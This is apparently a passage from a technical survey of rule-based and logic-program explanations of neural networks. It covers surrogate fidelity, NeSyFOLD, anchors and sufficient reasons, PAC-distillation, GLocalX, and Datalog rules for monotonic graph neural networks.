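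The test requires the network's decisions for both groups, which are enough to calculate the network's unfairness without a surrogate. The test adds evidence about whether someone chose the surrogate to conceal that unfairness. As another safeguard, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, one surrogate's apparent fairness is weak evidence that the network is fair.

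### What defenders of surrogates can still claim

If a theory has high fidelity on fresh inputs from the relevant distribution, we can use it to predict the network's outputs on that distribution, however the network computes them. High fidelity can also support conclusions about groups of outputs, such as the limit on hidden unfairness.

When several theories fit equally well, running the network on more inputs can often distinguish them. The two theories with 93.75% fidelity differ only on 0110 and 1001, so running the network on those two inputs reveals the error in each. For larger networks, one can search for inputs that are realistic enough to matter and on which the theories differ, then run the network on them. *Position* (2024) similarly recommends using explanations to question models and comparing several good models, rather than using one explanation to justify a decision.

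*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that a collection of imperfect explanations can improve learning. One of its theorems bounds how much worse a model guided by an explanation can be than the best model, with the bound shrinking to zero as the explanation approaches the true one. This supports using approximate explanations, but "fidelity" in the theorem means closeness to a true explanation, which agreement with a network's outputs does not establish.

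A surrogate can also replace the network. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out that if a distilled tree makes the predictions itself, presenting it as their explanation is reasonable, even if chance partly determined its structure. The tree's fidelity to the old network then no longer matters for the explanation, but its accuracy matters more.

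## Vocabulary, size and when a small theory exists

How short a logic program can be depends on the predicates it may use. An exact theory of the four-input network (output 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3) needs nine conditions if rule bodies may use only the inputs, but eight if they may also use a predicate for the exception, as in `out :- a, not exception.`

### Defaults and exceptions

The name saves only one condition here because the default "1 if a is 1" has a single exception. Suppose a default has m exceptions, each with k conditions of its own. A program with the atom `exception` needs one rule for the default and one for each exception, with 2 + mk conditions in total. Without the atom, every rule has to exclude every exception by listing one condition that fails in each. There are kᵐ ways to choose these conditions, and each choice needs its own rule with m + 1 conditions. If every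 exception has three conditions, the sizes are:

| Exceptions | With `exception` | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 rules, 5 conditions | 3 rules, 6 conditions |
| 2 | 3 rules, 8 conditions | 9 rules, 27 conditions |
| 3 | 4 rules, 11 conditions | 27 rules, 108 conditions |
| 5 | 6 rules, 17 conditions | 243 rules, 1,458 conditions |

The longer theory's one advantage is that each of its rules is correct by itself. A reader who sees only `out :- a, b.` learns something true about the four-input network. A reader cannot apply `out :- a, not exception.` without finding every rule for `exception`.

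Any theory becomes short if the vocabulary is rich enough. If an atom `positive` is true exactly when the network outputs 1, the theory `out :- positive.` is exact and has only one condition, but it explains nothing. Comparing theories by their number of conditions is therefore fair only when the reader already understands their predicates, as with ingredients but not the principal components of recipes. For images, the inputs are pixels, and no short rule about individual pixels would describe a bathroom, so someone has to find suitable predicates first.

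### Filters as predicates

A convolutional neural network applies many small filters to an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, turn the filters of the last convolutional layer into predicates:

1. Run the network on the training images and record the norm (overall strength) of each feature map.
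2. Give each filter a threshold equal to 0.6 times its mean norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. The filter's predicate is true of an image if the norm is above the threshold.
3. Learn rules from the resulting table of ones and zeros. The learner, FOLD-SE-M, produces defaults with exceptions, as FOLD does.
4. Name the predicates.

Before the last step, a rule might read "class 2 if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is not, and exception 1 does not apply". With names, it becomes:

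```
target(X,bathroom) :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

The names come from images in which people have labelled each pixel with the object it belongs to. For each filter, the naming program takes the ten images with the highest norms and keeps the areas where the filter responds. It then scores each kind of object by how much of those areas it covers. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the user allows a margin of 0.1 below the top score, the name combines cabinets and doors.

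The finished program replaces all the layers after the last convolutional one. Padalkar and colleagues compare it with an earlier system by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, which also extracts logic programs from filters. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, a method that ties each class to a few strongly active filters. The table gives fidelity, followed by the number of conditions:

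| Images | Original network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD on the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms and bedrooms | 97% | 89% (52) | 93% (28) | 93% (12) |
| Three kinds of room | 94% | 82% (118) | 85% (49) | 87% (16) |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 65% (171) | 67% (131) | 70% (30) |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 39% (208) | 46% (131) | 49% (65) |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | 98% | 73% (626) | 75% (418) | 85% (99) |

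When the network classifies two kinds of room, a program with 28 conditions matches it on 93% of images, but with ten kinds, a program with 131 conditions matches it on fewer than half. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the thresholds, which reduce each filter to "on" or "off". More filters matter when there are more classes, so this discards more information. The number of classes is not the only factor, since fidelity is higher for 43 traffic signs than for five kinds of room. The researchers suggest this is because traffic signs have clear edges.

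The shortest programs in the table describe the retrained networks. Retraining changes the network, so these programs don't help explain one already in use. Later work also changes the training. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, train filters to be nearly on or off from the start. This made the rule sets 53% smaller on average and reduced the accuracy gap between program and network to 3%.

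### Concepts that people choose

Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, start with named concepts instead. The user lists the concepts and labels some images for each. For every concept, a small "mapping network" learns to predict from the main network's activations whether the concept applies. An induction system then learns a theory that derives the main network's output from these predictions.

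Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, present results for artificial pictures of trains. The main networks recognise three types of train, and a train is of type A if it is either a war train or an empty train. The induction system found exactly this definition when the user supplied concepts about whole trains (left). With concepts about wagons, it found a theory that simplifies to the one on the right:

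```
type_a :- war_train.      type_a :- passenger_car, reinforced_car.
type_a :- empty_train.    type_a :- not passenger_car, not freight_wagon.
```

The right-hand theory shows what the two concepts on the left mean. Across the three types, concepts appear six times in the theories about whole trains, which agree with the networks on 98.8% to 99.8% of images. Concepts appear eleven times in the theories about wagons, which agree on 94.6% to 98.2%. The whole-train vocabulary gives theories that are shorter and more faithful to the networks' outputs, but the user had to know which concepts to supply.

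Leite and colleagues also show how directly a network represents a concept. In an earlier experiment, a mapping network recognised an empty train with 99% accuracy from two of the main network's 10,480 activations. Recognising a freight wagon took 453 activations, and accuracy was only 93%. The mapping networks were most accurate on the concepts that mattered for the main network's task. This suggests that the main network uses those concepts but doesn't prove it, because a mapping network can also work out a concept from activations that merely preserve information about the picture.

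### Transformers and sparse features

NeSyFOLD depends on individual filters detecting visual concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this modular structure as an advantage of convolutional networks over transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) therefore adds a layer to the transformer, modeled on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few active features. Each unit in the new layer is either on or off and serves as a predicate.

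*NEUROLOGIC* extracts rules directly from deep networks, without the layer-by-layer substitution that makes earlier methods computationally demanding. It was motivated by how hard it is to apply those methods to transformers and to find high-level predicates for images and language.

Features still need names, and *Inside the Visual Mind* reports that interpreting the features of sparse autoencoders for vision transformers is subjective and hard to do at scale. It also reports limited control over which concepts the features cover. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses a vision-language model to list visual concepts in the training images of each class. The system combines related concepts into rules and checks new images for each concept. Its predicates therefore have readable names from the start, but they are not connected to the units of an existing classifier, so the rules do not explain how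 that classifier works.

### What a wrong name costs

Renaming `bathtub` to `white_tiles` throughout a NeSyFOLD program does not change its fidelity, because the program only tests whether a filter is active. Measuring fidelity therefore will not detect a wrong name, which can mislead a reader who has only the picture and the name to go by.

Suppose half of all images contain a bathtub, and the filter named `bathtub` is active on 90% of those images and 30% of the others. A person who looks for a bathtub agrees with the filter on 80% of images. If a rule has three such conditions and the errors are independent, the person and the program agree on all three in only 51% of images. A person who applies the rules by eye may therefore not match the network closely, even if the program matches it almost perfectly.

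Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand. They took test images that the program classified correctly and looked at the areas to which the relevant filters responded. A name passed if at least one of its concepts was visible there, so names with more concepts had more chances to pass, and they did pass more often.

This check covers only predicates that are true. The condition `not bed(X)` holds whenever the filter is inactive, which may happen in a picture with a bed. The names come from the ten images with the strongest responses, but the predicate is also true of many images with weaker responses. If the standard deviation of a filter's responses is half their mean, the threshold is 95% of the mean, so the predicate could be true of about half of all images.

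A predicate's name can also be correct but incomplete. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) points out that one method's labels give the objects a unit responds to, but not the visual properties that cause the response. This matters when people reuse a predicate. For example, Padalkar and colleagues suggest recognising beaches without retraining by writing a rule that requires `sand` and `water`, but that rule will fail if the "sand" filter really responds to smooth, pale surfaces.

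Little is known about how much such errors matter to real readers. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning and found few that involved human participants.

### Three possibilities for a fixed vocabulary

Even with well-named predicates, a small theory may not exist. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study this problem for decision trees. They take a network with two possible outputs and a class H of simple tests, such as "feature 3 is above 0.5", and ask how deep a tree of these tests must be to match the network with error at most ε under a distribution P.

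Their main theorem applies if H has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs its tests can divide up in every possible way. Exactly one of the following is then true:

1. Under some distribution, there is a level of accuracy that no tree reaches.
2. Under every distribution, trees reach any accuracy, but no function of ε limits the depth they need.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε.

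So the necessary depth cannot, for example, grow slowly and predictably as the permitted error shrinks, because if any such limit on depth holds for all distributions, a constant limit does too. For classes with infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove a weaker version of the third case, in which the depth grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε.

A disc illustrates all three cases. Suppose a network outputs 1 for points within distance 1 of the centre.

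- If the tests can use only the horizontal coordinate, no tree can distinguish the centre from a point two units above it. When each of these points makes up half the inputs, every tree has an error of at least 50%.
- If the tests can use any straight line, polygons can approximate the disc as closely as desired. But if the inputs lie ever closer to the circle, the polygon needs ever more sides.
- If no inputs have a distance between 1 and 1.1, a regular octagon separates the two classes perfectly, whatever the distribution of the other inputs. The theory is one rule with eight conditions. If the gap is only a tenth as wide, a regular polygon needs 23 sides.

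Another of their examples shows how much a single predicate can matter. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and the network outputs 1 on all of them except 0. The available tests are "x = 1", "x = 2" and so on, with no test for 0. Suppose half of the inputs are 0 and the rest are evenly spread from 1 to n. A tree has to give the same output for 0 and all the numbers it doesn't test for, so to reach 90% fidelity it needs 800 tests when n is 1,000 and 800,000 when n is a million. This is an example of the second case, but adding the test "x = 0" turns it into the third, because the rule `out :- not zero.` then matches the network exactly.

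### Why there is no middle ground

The proof depends on whether shallow trees can always do better than chance. Suppose there is a depth d such that, for every distribution over inputs, some tree of depth d is right at least 55% of the time. Then, by the minimax theorem from game theory, any finite set of inputs has a random mixture of such trees that is right on each input with probability at least 55%.

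A majority vote over enough trees drawn from the mixture gives the right output on every input in the set. The number of trees needed depends on the 55% and the VC dimension, but not on ε or the size of the set. Attaching the trees to one another produces a single tree that computes the vote, and its depth does not depend on ε either. Because the VC dimension is finite, a tree of this depth that makes no errors on a large enough sample has an error of at most ε on the whole distribution.

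If no such d exists, then for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth do little better than chance. Mixing these distributions in suitable proportions gives a single distribution for which no fixed limit on depth holds.

Even when the depth is fixed, the best tree can change with the distribution and the desired accuracy. Bressan and colleagues extend the theorem to other measures of size, including the size of a logical circuit. A circuit can compute an intermediate result once and reuse it, as a logic program does with `exception`.

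### PAC-distillation

The theorem concerns whether small theories exist and leaves open how to find them. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines the task of finding them as PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let F be a class of source models, such as neural networks, and G a class of target models, such as small decision trees. A distillation algorithm receives a model f from F and random inputs from an unknown distribution D. For every f and every D, it must return a model g from G that satisfies

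P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An ordinary learning algorithm would receive only the sampled inputs and their labels. A distillation algorithm also receives the network itself, so it can inspect the weights and call the network on any input.

If F and G are countable and every model in F has arbitrarily close counterparts in G, distillation needs a number of samples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the error and δ is the probability of failure. For an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, this expression is about 300, however large the classes are. But the result does not provide a fast algorithm.

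Boix-Adserà also defines an "agnostic" version, in which g only has to come within ε of the best model in G. Fossemò and colleagues define an approximation the same way. For some classes, no finite number of samples is enough to meet even this weaker requirement.

An algorithm can distil some functions quickly just by calling the network. Suppose a network has 100 binary features but its output depends on only four. Given two inputs with different outputs, the algorithm can change half of the features in which they differ, call the network again, and keep halving the difference until one feature that matters remains, which takes about seven calls. Finding a small decision tree using only calls to the network is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely.

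### Recovering a tree from activations

Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by assuming the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the network's activations already contain the parts of the tree. Each path from the root of the tree corresponds to a conjunction, such as "a and not d". Let φ(x) be the list of the network's internal activations on input x. The hypothesis is that for each conjunction there are weights w of limited size such that w · φ(x) is 1 when the conjunction is true and 0 when it is false.

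The assumption is about activations, so a network may violate it even if a small tree matches all its outputs. The four-input network, for example, has no hidden units, and no multiple of its single output equals "a and not d".

When the assumption holds, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the empty path.
2. Extend each path by one condition, in every possible way.
3. For each new path, fit a linear function of the activations to its conjunction. Discard the path if the fit is poor.
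4. Repeat the second and third steps up to the chosen depth.
5. For each remaining path, estimate how often its conjunction is true when the network outputs 1 and how often when it outputs 0.
6. Combine the remaining paths into the tree with the highest estimated fidelity.

The third step keeps the search manageable. Boix-Adserà proves that activations and weights of limited size can represent only a limited number of conjunctions, so the search keeps few paths. For an arbitrary distribution, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the tree but exponential in the tree's depth. For uniformly distributed inputs, it is polynomial in all three.

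Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees over 100 binary inputs, with five trees for each depth. In these tests, the algorithm kept a fixed number of the best-fitting paths at each level:

| Depth of tree | Paths kept per level | Inputs on which the recovered tree is right | Share of possible conjunctions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 1.4% |
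| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 94–100% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 0.02% |

Each tree in the last row still required about 539,000 linear fits, although a tree of depth five has at most 31 tests. The setting was also favourable, because each network had learned a function that a small tree computes exactly, and the network's inputs could already be used as predicates. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks also learn functions that no small tree can express.

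### Small theories of large networks

Many large networks fall into the third case of the trichotomy because an exact tree of bounded size exists, but the bound helps a reader only if it is small. If a network has 34 binary inputs and the vocabulary has a predicate for each, a tree that tests all of them is exact. Its depth never exceeds 34, but it may have 17 billion leaves. A network of rectified linear units also has an exact tree if the tests may combine features with any weights, because the network divides its inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. The tree's size may depend on the number of regions, which may be enormous.

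With simpler tests, even a simple network can be an example of the second case. Suppose a network outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 1, and each test compares x or y with a number. If the inputs alternate between points just above and just below the line x + y = 1, any rectangle that contains many of them contains about equal numbers of both. With enough points, a fixed number of rules then does little better than chance. This is a worst case over all distributions, though. In practice, most inputs may be far enough from the line for a few rules to work well.

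Boix-Adserà's result is more encouraging, but only for networks that already compute something small and represent its parts simply. Neither theorem shows whether a particular large network has a readable global theory, so one has to test the vocabulary directly. If two inputs have the same predicate values but different network outputs, every theory in that vocabulary is wrong on at least one of them.

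NeSyFOLD's 46% fidelity on ten kinds of room could result from such collisions or from rules that make poor use of the predicates. To find out which, one could train a large, unrestricted classifier on the same table of active and inactive filters, with the network's outputs as labels. If it matches the network on far more than 46% of new images, better or longer rules could raise the fidelity. If it does no better, the predicates are probably the problem.

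## Rules with guarantees, and global theories built from local rules

A local method fits its rule to inputs near one query, but the rule's conditions usually hold for other inputs too. Someone who reads "the bank denies loans to clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900" will apply it to every such clerk, including many who differ from the query in other ways. Coverage and precision describe how well that works. Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule's body, and precision is the share of those inputs on which the network gives the rule's output.

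The four-input network outputs 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the rule `out :- b, c.` has 25% coverage and 75% precision, because it covers four inputs and the network outputs 1 on three of them. Adding `not d` raises the precision to 100% and halves the coverage.

### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor for a query x is a rule whose conditions all hold for x and whose precision reaches a threshold τ:

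P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule) ≥ τ.

Here z comes from a distribution of perturbed inputs. The search starts with an empty body and adds conditions one at a time. For each candidate rule, it samples inputs that satisfy the body, calls the model on them and estimates the rule's precision. Among the rules that meet the precision threshold, which is 0.95 by default, it ranks those with greater coverage higher.

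At the query 0110, with all sixteen inputs equally likely, no rule with fewer than three conditions passes, and the anchor is `out :- b, c, not d.` If d is instead 1 on only 4% of inputs, the rule `out :- b, c.` fails only when a is 0 and d is 1, which happens on 2% of the inputs it covers. Its precision is then 98%, so it becomes the anchor even though the network still outputs 0 on 0111, because an anchor can have exceptions if they are rare under the input distribution.

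Anchors can also contain conditions that don't affect the model's prediction. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, gives an example in which the word "indie" appears in four anchors for a model that does not depend on it. The paper attributes this to the default search procedure, since an exhaustive search provably avoids the problem.

### Sufficient reasons

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a sufficient reason for a query x as a set S of features such that every input that agrees with x on S has the output f(x), and no proper subset of S has this property. The rule "if the features in S have the same values as in x, then the output is f(x)" therefore holds without exception over the whole input space.

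The deletion algorithm finds one such set:

1. Start with all the conditions that describe the query.
2. Pick a condition and let its feature vary, along with every feature already dropped.
3. If the output can change, keep the condition. Otherwise drop it.
4. Repeat until every condition has had its turn.

On the query a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0, the network outputs 1. The output stays fixed as long as the lowest possible sum is at least 3:

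| Condition tested | Conditions still in force | Lowest possible sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | b = 1, c = 1, d = 0 | 4 | drop |
| b = 1 | c = 1, d = 0 | 2 | keep |
| c = 1 | b = 1, d = 0 | 2 | keep |
| d = 0 | b = 1, c = 1 | 2 | keep |

The result is `out :- b, c, not d.`, which is sound but covers only 0110 and 1110, two of the sixteen inputs.

One pass over the features is enough because adding conditions to a rule never breaks its guarantee. If dropping a condition breaks the guarantee, dropping it later, when fewer other conditions remain, would break it too. The procedure therefore needs one check per feature, although the number of possible subsets is exponential in the number of features.

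A query can have several sufficient reasons, and the order of testing determines which one the algorithm finds. On 1110, testing a first leads to `b, c, not d` again. Testing d first, then c, leads to `a, b`, which is shorter and covers four inputs. The query's four sufficient reasons are the bodies of the four rules that subset search extracts from this network.

In a larger network, the lowest possible sum can't be found by inspection, so a solver checks whether a condition can be dropped. The solver takes the network as a set of constraints and searches for an input that satisfies the remaining conditions but has a different output. If no such input exists, the solver has proved that the condition is unnecessary. Any input it finds is a counterexample to the shorter rule.

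### How often anchors have counterexamples

The same check can test a rule from any other method. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied it to anchors for boosted decision trees, with 50 trees of depth three per class. They looked for counterexamples anywhere in the input space, then used the deletion algorithm to turn each anchor into a sufficient reason:

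| Data | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in anchor | Average conditions in sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Redundant conditions were much rarer. At most 1.7% of the anchors on any dataset were sound but longer than necessary.

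An anchor fails for a small model of theirs, which has seven trees that each test one feature. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for this prediction is a rule about hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also satisfies this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Half of the anchor's conditions are irrelevant to the model, because none of its trees tests hair or teeth. The sufficient reason has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Based on the model's scores, replacing "a tail" with "venomous" gives a second sufficient reason for the same snake.

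These failure rates are consistent with the anchors' claimed precision. A single counterexample shows that a rule is not sound, but an anchor with a precision threshold of 0.95 may be wrong on one in twenty of the inputs it covers. The solver can also pick combinations of values that no real applicant has. The counterexamples matter if an organisation relies on a rule as a promise ("no one who meets these conditions will be refused"), but precision on realistic inputs matters more if it wants to know what usually happens.

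Restricting the solver to permitted inputs narrows the gap between the two. At the query 1100, the four-input network's sufficient reasons are `a, b` and `a, not d`, with two conditions each. If the inputs come from a form that requires users to tick exactly one of b and c, then `a` alone is sufficient.

### The price of a proof

Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, compared anchors with solver-proved sufficient reasons on the same random forests. The table shows four of their datasets:

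| Data | Anchor: conditions | Anchor: coverage | Sufficient reason: conditions | Sufficient reason: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.1 | 36% | 18.8 | 3% |
| Car ratings | 2.2 | 21% | 4.9 | 19% |
| Taiwanese credit | 1.6 | 61% | 42.6 | 4% |
| Congressional votes | 2.2 | 42% | 9.9 | 19% |

The condition counts overstate the difference somewhat. The Taiwanese data have only 23 features, so a rule with 42.6 conditions must test some features several times, and Takemura and Inoue had turned off the step that simplifies such rules. The coverage figures do not have this problem. On held-out data the anchors were right on 98% to 100% of the inputs they covered, so in these tests requiring a proof prevented few errors and usually eliminated most of the coverage.

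The sufficient reasons had an average precision of 99% on three datasets, although a proved rule cannot have exceptions and should have a precision of 100%. Perhaps the forest that the solver encoded differed slightly from the one that made the predictions.

Anchors can also be long. For boosted trees, Takemura and Inoue found anchors that averaged 15 to 142 conditions on all but one of the datasets they could run, and these anchors covered at most 5% of inputs.

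Sufficient reasons can shorten the rules of an already readable theory. Marques-Silva objects to calling decision trees interpretable, because a path through a tree can contain conditions that are unnecessary for its output. In Takemura and Inoue's results for single trees on the income data, the path for a query averaged 8.7 conditions and covered 10% of inputs, while a sufficient reason averaged 5.3 conditions and covered 33%. The same simplification would work on any surrogate tree.

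### Network sizes within reach of a solver

Encoding a network of rectified linear units for a solver takes one yes-or-no variable per unit to record whether the unit is on, and each variable can double the solver's work. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, reduce this work with interval arithmetic, a technique related to validity interval analysis. Before each solver call, they compute the range of values that each unit can take under the conditions still in force. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, they can drop the condition under test without calling the solver.

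In their example, when one input varies, the predicted class scores between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other class between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so the input cannot change the prediction. When ranges do overlap, the solver is still needed, because interval arithmetic can make them too wide. Even then, the ranges often show that a unit is always on or always off, so its yes-or-no variable can be removed.

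Gomes and colleagues report total times for batches of queries. Dividing by the number of queries gives these averages:

| Data | Network | Solver alone | With interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, 60 inputs | 8 layers of 12 units | 7.7 s | 2.8 s |
| Small digits, 64 inputs | 6 layers of 12 units | 19.5 s | 2.1 s |
| MNIST digits, 784 inputs | 4 layers of 8 units | 73 s | 122 s |
| MNIST digits, 784 inputs | 6 layers of 8 units | 459 s | 126 s |

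The second row shows their best result, an 89% reduction. On some smaller networks, the extra steps take more time than they save. For the last network, the solver took only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds spent on twenty images, so the extra steps took nearly all the rest, although Gomes and colleagues describe them as adding minimal overhead.

The tests covered networks with three to eight layers of 3 to 16 units. Even the recipe networks of Fossemò and colleagues, which have three layers of 64 units, are larger.

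### Joining local rules with GLocalX

Local rules are easy to combine if they are all sound, because they can never contradict one another and adding more only increases coverage. For the four-input network, the sufficient reasons for the eight inputs with output 1 form an exact global theory with four rules.

Rules without a proof may be wrong away from their queries, so they need editing first. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start from one LORE rule for each record in a sample and treat each rule as a small theory. GLocalX then repeats three steps:

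1. Find the two theories that cover the most similar sets of records, measured by the Jaccard coefficient.
2. Merge them.
3. Keep the merged theory if it scores at least as well on a criterion that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules.

The process stops when no merge helps. A final filter keeps only the rules with the highest fidelity.

Merging uses two operations. A *join* combines rules with the same output by loosening their conditions. For example, it turns "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" into "deny anyone aged 40 or over". A *cut* applies to rules with different outputs. It leaves the higher-fidelity rule unchanged and restricts the other.

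The published example of a cut restricts the weaker rule too much. The stronger rule denies loans of at least 10,000 to unemployed people aged 25 or over. The weaker rule accepts managers aged 20 or over who want more than 8,000. After the cut, the weaker rule applies only to managers aged 20 to 25 who want 8,000 to 10,000. The stronger rule never covered a 30-year-old manager who wants 9,000, and after the cut the weaker rule doesn't either.

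The finished theory can still contain rules that conflict, and it can leave inputs uncovered. If several rules apply, the most accurate one decides. If none applies, the theory outputs the majority class. For the two neural networks they tested, Setzu and colleagues report the following fidelity, with the size of each theory in brackets:

| Theory | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 91.2% (5) | 75.9% (3) |
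| All local rules, unedited | 88.0% (6,838) | 62.7% (1,515) |
| CPAR, a rule learner | 92.9% (100) | 82.1% (69) |
| Decision tree | 91.7% (1,068) | 78.9% (1,014) |
| Decision tree of depth four | 90.8% (28) | 78.0% (30) |

Each of LORE's rules for the reoffending data describes the network well around its own query, but the second row shows that together they match the network on fewer than two thirds of new cases. Three edited rules match it more often than all 1,515 do. Stricter filtering alone can also raise fidelity. On the income network, keeping ten rules instead of 53 raised it from 87.2% to 91.1%.

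Learners that fit a global theory directly to the network's outputs did as well or better, though with larger theories. The sizes may not be comparable. A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, so it cannot yield 28 or 30 rules, and the counts for trees probably include internal nodes. Setzu and colleagues also do not report the fidelity of always predicting the majority class, which would show how much of the agreement comes from the default.

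The one theory they print, for a random forest that predicts reoffending, has six rules and 86% fidelity. Three of the six only add conditions to another rule with the same output, so in ordinary logic they are redundant. They can still affect the result because conflicts are settled by accuracy, and a narrower rule may be accurate enough to override a conflicting rule when the broader one is not. A reader therefore needs to know each rule's accuracy to apply the theory. The outputs also look reversed. Men under 45 with four or more prior offences are classified as "non-recidivous", but the accompanying table gives the recidivist group an average of 9.9 prior offences.

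*CFIRE* (2025) builds a global theory from a different kind of local explanation. A local explainer first marks the important features for each sampled input. CFIRE then finds sets of features that recur across many inputs and learns rules that use only those sets. Different explainers, or different models with equal accuracy, can lead to different rules, so the evaluation used 50 models for each task.

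### Selecting rules from tree ensembles

Takemura and Inoue skip the sampling and take their rules from inside the model. In a random forest or a set of boosted trees, every path from a root to a leaf is a candidate rule, and its output is the most common class among the training examples that satisfy it. The forest for the COMPAS data yields about 23,000 candidates. An answer set program then chooses among them. In simplified form:

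```
1 { pick(R) : predicts(R,K), ok(R) } 5 :- class(K).
ok(R)  :- rule(R), not bad(R).
bad(R) :- covers(R,S), S < 5.
:~ pick(R), accuracy(R,A). [-A@2, R]
:~ pick(R), length(R,L). [L@1, R]
```

The first line picks between one and five acceptable rules for each class. The next two exclude rules that cover less than 5% of the examples. The weak constraints reward accuracy first and brevity second. A user with other priorities can change a line, for instance to reward precision or cap the total number of conditions.

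For a local explanation, the candidate rules come only from the paths that the query follows, one per tree, and each rule's head is the ensemble's output for that query. This leaves far fewer candidates to search, but a rule is not guaranteed to match the ensemble on other inputs, because one tree's path does not determine how the other trees vote. On random forests, the local rules had a precision of 71% to 99%. Takemura and Inoue state that they aim to mimic the model's behaviour and do not offer formally correct explanations.

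For global explanations, the program selected very few rules, averaging one or two for random forests. Fidelity on the fourteen datasets ranged from 53% to 100%. RuleFit, which combines rules from a forest in a weighted sum, had a fidelity of 81% to 100% but used up to 736 terms.

Rules can again conflict or leave inputs uncovered, so Takemura and Inoue apply them in sequence, let the first one that fits decide, and give uncovered inputs the most common class in the training data. This default explains some of the worst results. On four datasets (radar signals, kidney disease, chess endgames and congressional votes), the theories for random forests reproduce all of the forest's positive outputs, and their precision equals their fidelity. This is possible only if the theory practically always outputs the positive class. That class is the most common in all four datasets, so the selected rule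 apparently had the same output as the default and changed nothing.

### Sound rules for graph neural networks

Some architectures make soundness much easier to check. A graph neural network takes a set of facts, such as who pays whom, and predicts new ones. Each layer updates every object's features using those of its neighbours. Datalog is well suited to describing such a network. It consists of logic programs with variables but without function symbols and, in its basic form, without "not".

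Suppose a network marks a customer x as suspicious when

2 · max flagged(y) ≥ 1,

where the maximum runs over everyone whom x pays, and flagged(y) is 1 or 0. The following rule is then sound for every possible set of facts:

```
suspicious(X) :- pays(X,Y), flagged(Y).
```

Running the network once, on the two facts in the rule's body, is enough to prove this. If it outputs the head for those facts, it also does so for any larger set that contains such a pair, because extra facts can only raise the score. The argument extends to many layers if all the weights between them are non-negative, the activation functions never decrease and each layer combines neighbours by taking a maximum.

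If a layer instead adds up the features of a node's neighbours, the network can count. A rule for "at least two flagged payees" needs two payees, Y and Z, and the condition that they differ. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) proves that networks with non-negative weights and either kind of layer always have an equivalent program. Applying the program's rules once gives the same facts as the network on every dataset, as the operator T_P does for the simpler networks built from logic programs.

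The argument fails if the network has negative weights. Suppose the network above also subtracts 0.1 for each payee whose identity the bank has verified. A customer with one flagged payee and ten verified ones scores 2 − 1 = 1 and is still suspicious, but an eleventh verified payee lowers the score to 0.9, and the customer is no longer suspicious. No Datalog rule for `suspicious` is then sound, because we can add eleven verified payees to whatever facts the rule's body requires, and the rule will still fire but the network will not classify the customer as suspicious.

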